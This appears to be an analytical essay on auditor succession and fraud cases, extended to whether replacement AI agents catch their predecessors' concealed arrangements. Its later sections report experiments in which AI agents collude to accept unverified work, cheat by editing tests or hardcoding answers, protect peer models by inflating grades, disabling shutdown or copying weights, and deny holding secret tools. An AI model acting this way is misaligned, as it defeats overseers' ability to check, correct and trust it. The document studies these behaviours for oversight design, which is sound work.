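The old auditor has to respond to these questions on specific subjects instead of choosing what to mention, which makes it harder to mislead by omission in the way Crundwell's list did. It may hold back in unusual circumstances, such as a lawsuit, but must then say that its answer is limited. It also needs the client's permission to speak. If the client refuses, the new auditor should ask why and consider turning the job down.

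The new auditor should also ask for the working papers, which record the tests and reasoning behind the last audit. The standard is weaker here, because it lets the old firm decide which papers, "if any", to show. In return for wider access, the old firm may want the new one to promise not to tell anyone whether the earlier audit met the PCAOB's standards, and not to testify about that audit's quality. These terms come from a sample letter, and no firm has to accept them. A successor that does accept them has a better chance of spotting a bad audit but is less free to report it.

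The PCAOB fined Marcum Asia $100,000 for mishandling the formalities of passing an audit to its successor, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly*. Gridsum, a software company in Beijing, dismissed Marcum Asia before the firm had finished auditing it. Marcum Asia had already sent its draft papers to the successor, Haoxin, without agreeing how Haoxin could use them.

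In the European Union, the outgoing auditor has less choice. Regulation 537/2014 covers what it calls public-interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Under Article 18, on the "hand-over file", the old auditor must give the new one access to its detailed reports to the audit committee from previous years, and to anything it told the authorities about serious breaches of the law or threats to the company's survival. It must also be able to prove to its regulator that it did so. In Ireland, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510* (2026), from the audit regulator IAASA, adds that the new auditor must get access to all relevant information about the company, including the most recent audit.

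India's conduct rules, by contrast, forbid the outgoing auditor from sharing working papers, so the new one has to rebuild the opening figures from the client's records and the signed accounts, as BCAJ's *Significance of Auditing Opening Balances SA 510* explains. This forces a fresh look, but largely at records the client supplies.

### What a new auditor can take on trust

The Irish rules are a local version of ISA 510, the international standard on opening balances, which are the figures a company carries into the new year. The new auditor must check that the company has brought last year's closing figures forward correctly and applied suitable accounting policies. It must also do at least one of three things: review the old auditor's papers, see whether this year's audit work also supports the opening figures, or test those figures directly.

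In principle, the old papers can be enough, but according to IAASA, that depends on the old auditor's competence and independence. The new auditor may have to judge these qualities partly from the same papers, which can be tidy even if the old firm accepted whatever the managers told it.

The PCAOB lets a new auditor use the predecessor's working papers and answers as evidence about opening balances, but the new auditor is solely responsible for its conclusions. The new auditor may not cite the predecessor's work as part of the basis for its opinion. The rule is stricter when a company asks a new firm to re-audit a past year. The papers and answers can help the firm plan that work, but they are never enough to support an opinion.

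ISA 510 suggests a different fresh check for each kind of opening balance. None of them is foolproof:

| Opening balance | Fresh check | How a dishonest company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Money customers owe | See whether they pay in the new year | Pay the bill itself through another company |
| Stock in the warehouse | Count it now and work backwards | Falsify the records of purchases and sales since |
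| Investments and long-term debt | Ask the bank or lender to confirm them | Forge the reply |

A new auditor sometimes has to work backwards from a later count to check the stock at the start of the year. Suppose a firm takes over an audit in June and counts 900 machines in the warehouse. The company has bought 500 since 1 January and sold 650, so it should have started the year with 900 − 500 + 650 = 1,050. The books record 1,400, so 350 machines are missing. If each cost €1,000 and nobody notices, a €350,000 loss from the old auditor's time will be counted as goods used up this year, and this year's profit will be too low by that amount.

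An auditor that cannot get enough evidence about the opening figures has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. The auditor has an advantage over a loan officer or a stand-in, who may have only a vague suspicion to take to the boss, because it can tell shareholders exactly what it could not check.

If a new American auditor believes that accounts its predecessor approved may need revising, it should ask the client to tell the old firm and arrange a meeting of all three. That makes sense for an honest mistake, but in a fraud it may warn the people responsible, a risk that Dixon's mayor avoided. If the client refuses or the outcome is unsatisfactory, the new auditor should consider resigning and may want to consult a lawyer.

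### Parmalat kept its old auditor where it mattered

Italian law limited listed companies to nine years with the same audit firm. Parmalat therefore had to replace Grant Thornton's Italian firm in 1999, and chose Deloitte's. But the rule applied to the listed parent company, and Grant Thornton kept auditing some of the subsidiaries. One was Bonlat, a Cayman Islands finance company that Parmalat had created around the time of the change. Prosecutors later alleged that Parmalat had moved its false assets to Bonlat so that Deloitte would not examine them.

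At the end of 2002 Bonlat claimed to have €3.95 billion in an account at Bank of America in New York. Grant Thornton asked the bank to confirm this, and in March 2003 received a letter of confirmation on the bank's letterhead. On 19 December 2003 Bank of America announced that the account did not exist and the letter was forged. Parmalat sought protection from its creditors within days, with debts of more than €14 billion.

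Grant Thornton said it was a victim of the fraud, but according to press reports it had let its request to the bank go out through Parmalat's mail. If so, it sent the right question to the right institution through a channel that the company controlled, the same weakness as in Dixon. A new auditor at Bonlat might have looked up the bank's address and written to it directly, or might have made the same mistake.

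Deloitte helped expose the fraud, but only after more than four years as the group's auditor. In autumn 2003 it would not vouch for the value of about €500 million that Parmalat said it had invested in Epicurum, another Cayman company. The regulator and investors began asking for details, and Parmalat could not produce the money. For Bonlat's figures, Deloitte had relied on Grant Thornton, the firm that the nine-year rule was meant to replace.

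Today's European rule might not prevent this division of work. Once an audit firm reaches its maximum term, neither it nor the members of its network within the EU may audit "the same public-interest entity" for four years, but a Cayman finance company is not such an entity and a Cayman audit firm is outside the EU. The group's auditor is now fully responsible for its opinion on the whole group, which gives it a strong reason to look into such a subsidiary, but the old firm can still send the letters.

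### Olympus replaced the auditor that asked questions

At Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and endoscopes, the outgoing auditor had doubts that the new one needed to hear. The company had been hiding investment losses since the 1990s. It transferred the bad investments, at their original prices, to funds that it secretly financed. Later it overpaid for other companies and used the excess to cover the funds' losses. The overpayments appeared in the books as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets bought. Olympus could then write down the goodwill as if it had made poor acquisitions.

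Olympus's auditor, KPMG AZSA, had found part of the scheme in 1999. Ten years later it challenged the roughly ¥73 billion Olympus had paid for three small Japanese companies, and the fees for advice on buying Gyrus, a British maker of medical equipment. Olympus wrote off about three-quarters of the three companies' cost and obtained a report from outside experts, who found nothing illegal. KPMG AZSA approved the accounts for the year to March 2009.

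Olympus then replaced KPMG AZSA with Ernst & Young ShinNihon and told investors that the old firm's term had ended. In March 2010, with the new auditor in place, it paid $620 million to buy back preferred shares that it had given the adviser on the Gyrus deal. This brought the adviser's total fees to $687 million, roughly a third of what Olympus had paid for Gyrus.

The fraud came out in 2011 after a Japanese magazine, Facta, wrote about the acquisitions. Michael Woodford, who had become president of Olympus that April, pressed his colleagues for an explanation, and the board dismissed him in October. He too was a successor, and his predecessor was still chairman. Outside investigators appointed by the company criticised both audit firms and the handover between them. A separate panel later decided that neither firm was legally liable.

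Two of the PCAOB's questions, about disagreements with management and the reasons for the change, are central to this case, but they help only if the outgoing auditor answers frankly. KPMG AZSA had just approved the accounts, so the more serious it made its doubts sound, the harder it would have been to explain why it had signed. The new firm also had a reason not to press, since it had just won a large client from a competitor that had argued with the managers. The investigators' criticism does not depend on either firm having reasoned this way, but a handover rule has to allow for the possibility.

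The Olympus case also shows a limit to asking outsiders for confirmation. A fund manager in Singapore later pleaded guilty in New York to helping with the concealment, which included sending false confirmations to the auditors. Checking the address would not have exposed the false confirmations, because they came from the person the auditors were supposed to ask.

### A new partner from the same firm

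We can't tell from two scandals how often new auditors find what old ones missed. Most of the research concerns the partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit, because partners change much more often than firms. American rules require the lead partner to leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. The EU allows seven years and requires a three-year break.

In 2014, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang published a study of China that used normally private records of the corrections auditors had required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's final year and in the first year after the rotation rule brought in a new partner. The increase in the final year resembles the behaviour of the Argentine loan officers, who reported bad news before a successor could. More corrections could also mean that the companies'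 draft accounts had got worse, but there is no obvious reason for that to happen just before and just after a scheduled change.

In the United States, researchers usually learn of errors in published accounts only when the company corrects them in a restatement. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, used companies' public correspondence with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to identify audit partners, who were sometimes copied in. They compared companies that had changed partners with companies that had not. After a change, companies discovered and announced more restatements, but their new accounts were no less likely to contain misstatements. The companies also made larger allowances for tax savings they might never be able to use, which suggests that some new partners questioned optimistic judgements their predecessors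 had accepted.

A much larger study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), used the PCAOB's confidential records to follow more than 3,300 clients of six big audit firms from 2008 to 2014, a period that included 3,852 changes of partner. Its measures of audit quality included restatements, warnings about weak controls, faults found by inspectors, and accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on accounting estimates rather than cash. It compared each client with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies.

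In the 2021 version of *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found that, on average, audit quality neither declined as partners stayed longer nor improved when new ones arrived. Their sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of 0.07 per cent of a company's assets, or $700,000 at a company with assets of $1 billion. They also found little support for the idea that new partners bring a fresh look.

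The one exception was that companies announced restatements more often in a new partner's first two years. This matters more for detecting hidden dealings than most of the other measures because an error hidden in the predecessor's time would come to light as a restatement. Most of the other measures largely describe the accounts that the new partner audits. With so many measures, one might change by chance, but Laurion and colleagues found the same pattern using a different method.

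It is less clear that the new partner caused the discoveries. About 38 per cent of the partner changes came before the five-year limit, and the discovery of a problem may have prompted some of these. *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, examined 3,973 changes and found that early ones often coincided with restatements or faults found by PCAOB inspectors. The link disappeared when a retirement or promotion explained the partner's departure.

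Some studies have found that audits get worse after a compulsory change of partner. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* examined partner changes that companies disclosed in their filings and found no benefit. It found limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain a serious misstatement after a compulsory change, especially where the audit firm was also fairly new to the client. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found signs that new partners at the four largest firms had difficulty in their first year, and that new partners elsewhere had difficulty for at least three years.

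These findings can be reconciled, because a new partner can uncover an old error in one part of the accounts and, while still learning the business, miss a new one in another. Rotation will therefore look better in a study that counts old errors coming to light than in one that counts errors in the new partner's first accounts. The effect of rotation also depends on the country. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for American audits to deteriorate much, given strict inspections and the risk of lawsuits. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) found in *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?* that compulsory changes of partner in China led to more critical audit opinions only in the less developed regions, where other checks on companies were presumably weaker.

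### How fresh is the new partner?

Audit firms also work hard to make a change of partner go smoothly. For large clients, they often choose the new partner well in advance to "shadow" the old one. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of this in the hours partners worked. At large clients, partners as a group worked more in the outgoing partner's final year, while the outgoing partner worked less. The incoming partner's hours then showed no first-year jump, unlike at smaller clients.

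Shadowing the outgoing partner probably prevents many beginner's mistakes, but a new partner who spends a year learning the client this way may also learn which explanations to accept. As with a written handover note, the newcomer has few ways to tell what the predecessor has left out.

When several senior members of the team changed together, the effects were larger. Companies were more likely to restate their accounts and announce restatements, and auditors were more likely to report weak controls. One reason may be that nobody was left to explain why last year's team had been satisfied. Firms may also replace a whole team when an audit is already in trouble, so the change may not explain the whole effect.

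EU regulation, by contrast, requires firms to rotate senior staff individually and gradually rather than replace the whole team at once. This preserves knowledge of the client, but every newcomer joins colleagues who have already accepted the previous year's figures.

In China, audit partners who are rotated off a client can return after only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* examined which ones did, and found that the old partner was more likely to return when the replacement had required large corrections just before the two years were up. A client would understandably want the old partner back in that case. A replacement who knows that the predecessor may soon return is in much the same position as a stand-in at a Chilean bank.

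### A new firm

A partner who finds an old error may expose their own firm to a lawsuit and embarrass a colleague. A new firm has neither problem and brings different staff and methods, so one would expect it to find more errors.

There is some evidence that new audit firms find more problems. Gipper and colleagues' sample included 431 changes of firm, which occurred in 2.3 per cent of the yearly audits. The new firms worked many more hours, although they charged considerably less at first, and were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a company's controls. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' audits, probably because the firms did not yet know the client well.

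Nearly all of these companies had changed audit firms by choice or because the old firm resigned. A company with aggressive accounting may look for a more lenient auditor, as Olympus appeared to do, and a cautious auditor may leave a client it distrusts. Companies that change firms are therefore likely to differ from those that do not, and the weaknesses that the new firm reports may have caused the change. Compulsory changes avoid much of this problem, but there are fewer of them to study. Firth and colleagues found that compulsory changes had no effect on the number of critical opinions in China.

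Another approach is to measure how long errors last. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reported that Singer and Zhang divided 3,465 companies by whether they had kept their audit firm for more than ten years. During the first ten years, each extra year with the same firm was associated with misstatements lasting about 2 per cent longer. After ten years, they lasted 18 per cent longer than after one year, so an error that would have lasted 24 months lasted about 28. Like the ACFE's survey of frauds, the figures cover only misstatements that somebody eventually found.

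Singer and Zhang found no further slowdown after ten years, and concluded that a fresh look has benefits only in the first ten years. But if an auditor that has served fifteen years is as slow as one that has served ten, replacing it might still bring the company back to the faster pace of a new firm.

Governments disagree about whether to force companies to change auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress ordered a study, which concluded in 2003 that compulsory firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits (Lennox, 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). The PCAOB asked for views on the idea in 2011 and later dropped it. The EU adopted a ten-year limit in 2014, but lets member states extend it to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. On Singer and Zhang's figures, the slowdown is already complete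 by the time a company reaches even the ten-year limit.

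## Whether a replacement AI agent is a fresh pair of eyes

A new audit firm brings different people to the client, but a replacement AI agent may have the same weights as its predecessor, in which case the two differ only in the context they are given.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. One supplier's agent offers faster delivery if the paying agent stops asking for signed delivery notes, and the paying agent agrees. The company then replaces the paying agent with an identical copy that starts with an empty context. The supplier's agent repeats the offer, and the copy accepts for the same reasons. The copy looks through the old payments and notices that the notes are missing, but sees nothing odd in that. The first three premises hold because the deal needed repeated waivers, the replacement interrupted them, and the copy saw records that its predecessor could not alter. The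 fourth premise fails because the copy does not recognise the missing notes as a sign of something wrong.

The example assumes that the first agent accepted the deal because of its weights alone. If weeks of contact with the supplier gradually led it to accept, a copy without that history might refuse. Whether a copy is useful therefore depends on whether the arrangement came from the weights or from that history.

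### Where an AI agent's arrangement can sit

| Where it sits | Does replacing the agent end it? | Does replacing the agent expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The predecessor's context window | Yes, unless the successor receives the transcript | Only if someone kept the transcript and reads it |
| Memory files | Only if the successor does not load them | Perhaps, if the successor treats them as evidence and not as instructions |
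| A scheduled process, such as a standing payment | No | Only if the successor looks for it or notices its effects |
| Another agent's memory | No, the other agent still expects its side of the deal | Perhaps, when the other agent asks for it |
| A disposition carried by the weights | Not if the successor has the same weights | Probably not if the successor has the same weights |

Shutting an agent down removes it more completely than forced leave removes a trader, because the agent cannot telephone the office as Rusnak could. But a scheduled process keeps running. If an arrangement exists only in the context window, deleting the context ends the arrangement and destroys the evidence, so the operator never learns that it existed. Unlike a bank, which cannot copy a trader's memory, the operator can preserve the evidence by keeping a copy of the predecessor's full context.

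The table may also miss some places. *Peer preservation in LLMs* reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they had built their own message board without permission. A new agent that found such a board could join an arrangement its operator didn't know about.

### Replacing one of two colluding agents

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what happens when a fresh agent takes over from one that has been colluding. Two agents checked short computer programs and then decided whether to accept each other's work. A rule let them accept a partner's work only after reading the complete log of the partner's checks. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, and a message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But each agent earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the true quality of the work, so it could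 usually expect more points from accepting.

Once both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, Cahyono saved their memories and continued from that point under different conditions. The experiment used 15 such pairs for each of three models.

In one condition, the reward stopped and a copy of the same model with an empty memory replaced one agent. The copy never accepted unverified work. Its partner, which still had its memory, accepted it in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56 per cent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The copy was a fresh pair of eyes here because the habit of accepting unverified work depended on memory, not on the weights alone.

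When the reward continued, the copy rejected at first but then learned to accept. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. When both agents were new, they colluded within five episodes in 2 of 15, 4 of 15 and 15 of 15 runs, respectively, so an experienced partner sped up collusion for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement was a different model.

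The thought experiment is therefore right about a copy that faces the same incentive, but only after a delay, since no pair colluded in the first episode after a replacement. An operator who wants the newcomer's opinion of the old practice should probably ask at once, while the newcomer still regards it as a breach. Cahyono measured only whether newcomers refused, so we do not know how many would have told anyone.

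The partners' behaviour would have given the replacement agents something to report. In one test, GPT-6-Luna agents read a notice that their partner was new and had no memory of earlier episodes, but they kept accepting at the same rate. None of the reasons they gave for their 146 verdicts mentioned the change. Like Modi's firms at Punjab National Bank, they behaved as though the old understanding still held.

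Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. Removing only one part of the memory, such as the past messages or the agents' private reflections, left some collusion in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and removed part. An operator who deletes only the suspicious passages may therefore fail to end the collusion.

These agents differed from a fraudster like Crundwell in that they were bending a rule they could not satisfy. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, whereas easier paperwork would not have stopped someone like Crundwell from stealing.

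A successor that reads its predecessor's transcript may pick up the predecessor's habits. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in simulated stock trading. Recent models mostly kept to their assigned goal when they worked alone, but they were still prone to abandon it when they continued from the context of an agent that had already done so. More explicit instructions helped only some models. An operator who keeps a transcript as evidence can therefore pass on the predecessor's faults by using it to start the successor's conversation.

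### When the weights carry it

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave coding tasks to 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. Each task came with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so code that followed the instructions could not pass them all. An agent could cheat by editing the tests or by writing code that returned the wrong answer in that one case so that the test would pass. A scripted fourth teammate said it had cheated, said it had left the test failing and reported it, or kept silent.

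With a silent teammate, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The teammate's messages made almost no difference to these four models. In 86 per cent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the expected wrong answer into its code before its first test run, which was before the teammate could post anything. All 180 GPT-5.6 Sol agents cheated, so replacing one with another would have changed nothing. These agents had nothing to renew and no partner to satisfy, so the first premise fails too.

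DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour varied more with what its teammate said. It cheated in 78 per cent of runs with a silent teammate, in 98 per cent after the teammate admitted cheating and in 45 per cent after the teammate described an honest report. A handover note could easily contain either message, although the teammate here was not a predecessor. Some agents treated one teammate's remark as a custom of the group. An agent running on Kimi K3 reasoned that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites".

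Copies of a model do not always act alike, since there is some randomness in what a model writes. Suppose a model accepts 30 per cent of the tempting offers that come its way. The following invented cases all fit that average:

| How the offers differ | Chance that a copy accepts an offer its predecessor accepted |
|---|---|
| Every offer has a 30% chance | 30% |
| Half have a 50% chance and half a 10% chance | 43% |
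| The model always accepts three in ten and never the rest | 100% |

The middle figure is (0.5² + 0.1²) / (0.5 + 0.1). It exceeds 30 per cent because an offer that the predecessor accepted is more likely to be one of the tempting ones. An operator cannot tell from the average acceptance rate which case applies, and would have to put the same offer to the model many times to find out.

In the last case, the second agent adds nothing to the first. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, generalises the point: "Two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor." A second monitor helps only if it can tell apart two situations that look identical to the first. An identical copy can do that if it has an independent record that its predecessor lacked, but it helps only if it also treats the difference as important.

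### The same model with an empty context

Operators have a more general reason to worry about appointing the same model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied *self-preference*, in which a language model asked to compare texts favours those it wrote. They found that self-preference was linked to a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

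A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or because it cannot tell which answer is better, especially on a question it has just got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, distinguished the second explanation from bias. They took questions on which the model acting as judge had given an inferior answer, and measured how often it still preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge preferred that one just as often, it was confused rather than biased towards its own answers.

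About half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant after this correction. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6 per cent of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same figure for a different quantity, so the individual results are more reliable. On a set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answers 39 per cent of the time, but only 7 percentage points remained after the correction. For Gemma 2 9B, 23 of 44 points remained. Among six Qwen2.5 models on the same requests, the three smallest showed no bias, and in the other three the bias rose with size, to 12 points for the largest. These models are old, and the pattern with size comes from one family.

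The predecessor's error gets through whether the judge is biased or confused. The remedy for bias is a different model, whereas a confused judge needs to be replaced with a more capable model or given better evidence.

This year's results differ on how much bias remains. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that models judge their own family more leniently.

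*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It tested ten leading models as monitors of code and of agents' actions. The models were most lenient toward something they had just done in the same conversation. This leniency shrank greatly or vanished when the action came from another model or a human. Starting the replacement agent with an empty context should therefore remove much of the problem, as long as the operator presents the predecessor's log as somebody else's work.

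However, an empty context may not improve the inspection by much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written, according to the run logs, by Claude Opus 4.6. On a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, the same model scored 28.6 per cent when it reviewed the pieces in a new session and 27.1 per cent in the session that had produced them. The difference could easily be due to chance. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026), by contrast, had presented a new session as the fix.

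### A newer version or another developer's model

A newer version of the predecessor will usually be more capable, and its training may have removed the tendency that caused the trouble. No experiment here tests a newer model taking over from an older one of the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found signs of favouritism within the Qwen family. It also found that an older LLaVA model tended to favour its successors. In a handover the newer model judges the older one, so only the Qwen result is much help.

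An operator might prefer another developer's model in the hope that it has different blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another, of 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

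Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Both increases are small compared with the overlap between models in general, so changing developer removes only a little of that overlap. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation for individual judges was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71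 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51 per cent to 41.

The overlap still appears in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of them.

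That last figure matters more for a handover than for a vote. If one successor out of several objects to a payment, someone can telephone the supplier to check, even if the other successors don't object. This works only for hard information, and someone also has to check the objections that turn out to be mistaken.

Song's experiment compares the two kinds of successor directly. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better or worse than one by the original model in a new session, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two by the original model found 42.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from Google did no better than the original. The evidence is rather shaky. Song worked alone,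 kept no raw output for the original model's reviews, and had to discard one run because he could not confirm the source of its results.

An operator is better off choosing a successor by its behaviour than by its brand. In Cahyono's rewarded condition, a DeepSeek newcomer joined in more readily than a newcomer of the same model as the old agent, while a GPT-6-Luna newcomer beside a DeepSeek or Gemini agent held out more. The operator could first test several candidates in the situation where the predecessor went wrong.

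### A human successor

A human successor does not share the predecessor model's weights and can visit the warehouse. None of these experiments included a human successor, so this comparison is based on reasoning alone. A human can read only a small part of what a busy agent has written and will probably ask for a summary. If another copy of the predecessor's model writes that summary, the human depends on the same judgement the handover was supposed to replace, much as Swanson depended on Crundwell's list. A human also has a career to consider, which can be a reason to speak up or keep quiet. A human may be most useful for questioning the counterparties about whatever the AI successors disagree on.

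### Nothing to lose

An AI successor might report more readily than a human one because it has no reputation to protect, no boss whose favour it needs and no friends in the office. If so, the fifth premise should be stronger for AI agents than for people.

Ozer and colleagues' experiment partly tests this, because none of its seven models had a career to protect. When a teammate had admitted cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 90 to 97 per cent of final reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87 per cent, and the other five models in 0 to 20 per cent. Lacking a career is evidently not enough to make an agent report cheating, and the differences must come largely from how the developers trained their models.

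GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was low because it never opened the teammate's message and so did not know of any cheating to report. The other four non-Claude models usually opened the messages, but most of their agents had also cheated, and an agent that treats a shortcut as normal has little reason to mention that a colleague took it too. No agent had instructions to look for misconduct, and a direct instruction might have raised the figures considerably.

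Other experiments have found models protecting each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) told a model about its past dealings with another, then gave it a task that would lead to the other's shutdown if done faithfully, such as grading poor work. All eight models sometimes protected the other model by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two models had worked together well. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

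*Peer preservation in LLMs* reports an attempt to repeat these results with five of the models. The effect went in the same direction, but some of the sizes differed, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs and suggests that the models are reluctant to cause serious harm to whoever is under review.

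The reluctance might reconcile the two sets of findings. Nobody told the agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment that a report would hurt the teammate, whereas in Potter and colleagues' experiment an honest grade meant the graded model would be shut down. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. If it is right, operators should get franker reports if they archive the predecessor and tell the successor they have done so. A stand-in would be least likely to report frankly if its report decided whether the predecessor came back.

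Having no career does not make agents candid about themselves either. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents playing a competitive game could accept a secret tool for colluding. Agents that had accepted the tool hid it in 72 of 456 continuations. When its only further choice was what to report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied having the tool every time, even when honesty carried no penalty. A later Claude Sonnet model was among those that reported a teammate so reliably, so candour about others may be weak evidence of candour in general. A successor should check the system's records before believing the predecessor's account.

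### What takes the place of a career

A loan officer inspects her predecessor's loans partly because the bank will soon blame her for them. An AI agent has no date after which it will be blamed for its predecessor's work unless its operator sets one, so its willingness to inspect that work has to come from its instructions and training.

Merely mentioning oversight seems to have little effect. When Ozer and colleagues told teams that a human auditor would read their chat, 31 per cent of agents reported the cheating teammate, compared with 29 per cent in teams that were not told. Cahyono deducted 10 points from agents for each improper acceptance and sent them an audit message naming the breach. Collusion fell from 83 to 19 per cent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100 to 82 per cent with DeepSeek and from 100 to 86 per cent with Gemini. Telling an agent to compare two records and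 list every difference would require less judgement, but neither experiment tried this.

Training can reward reporting directly, but the sizes of the reward and the penalty then determine how sure the agent should be before it reports. Suppose that a correct report earns *b* points, a false alarm loses *c* points and silence earns nothing. Reporting has a positive expected score when the probability *p* of a real problem satisfies *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a false alarm loses as many points as a correct report earns, the agent should report only when a problem is more likely than not. If a correct report earns nine times as many points as a false alarm loses, the agent should report whenever the probability is above 10 per cent.

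*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that reporting wrongdoing should be protected, and perhaps required, in artificial agents. The paper concerns disclosure outside the organisation, where a false alarm could do a lot of damage. A successor's mistaken report to its own operator does less harm, but still some.

AI reviewers already raise too many objections in some settings. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that reject sound work because they put their role as checkers ahead of the overall task. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), most false alarms by AI code reviewers came from criticising code on too little evidence or without understanding its context.

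Concealed arrangements are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 handovers hide something, and that a successor catches 90 per cent of those but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the honest ones. The operator receives 9 correct reports and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the reports are correct. If staff can check each report against an independent record in a few minutes, the reports are well worth checking. If each check takes a day, staff may start to ignore the reports, and then the fifth premise fails even though the successor did its job.

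## What an incoming AI agent must inherit and inspect

Staff can check a successor's reports quickly only if someone has kept the right records. With an AI agent, the operator also decides which of those records the successor sees. A successor that receives too little of its predecessor's state cannot detect a concealed arrangement, while one that receives too much may mistake the arrangement for normal practice and continue it.

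A human stand-in can draw on years of her own experience when she reads a colleague's files. An AI agent knows little about a particular job beyond what is in its context, so a predecessor's transcript can change how it behaves as well as what it knows.

The stock-trading experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* show how much this effect varies between models. The agents were instructed to maximise a fund's profit but kept receiving messages that pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

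In another version, the fund had to switch from low-emission shares to profitable ones partway through, and GPT-4o-mini handed the fund over to a successor ten rounds after the switch. Most successors recognised the right goal and invested new money to suit it, but they failed to sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. A purchasing agent that behaved like this would choose new suppliers properly but leave its predecessor's contracts running. The size of the effect depended heavily on the setting, so these results may not apply to other jobs.

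*Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, attributed the drift more to agents imitating patterns already in their context than to the length of the text. Shortening a transcript is therefore unlikely to help much if what remains still shows the predecessor's habits.

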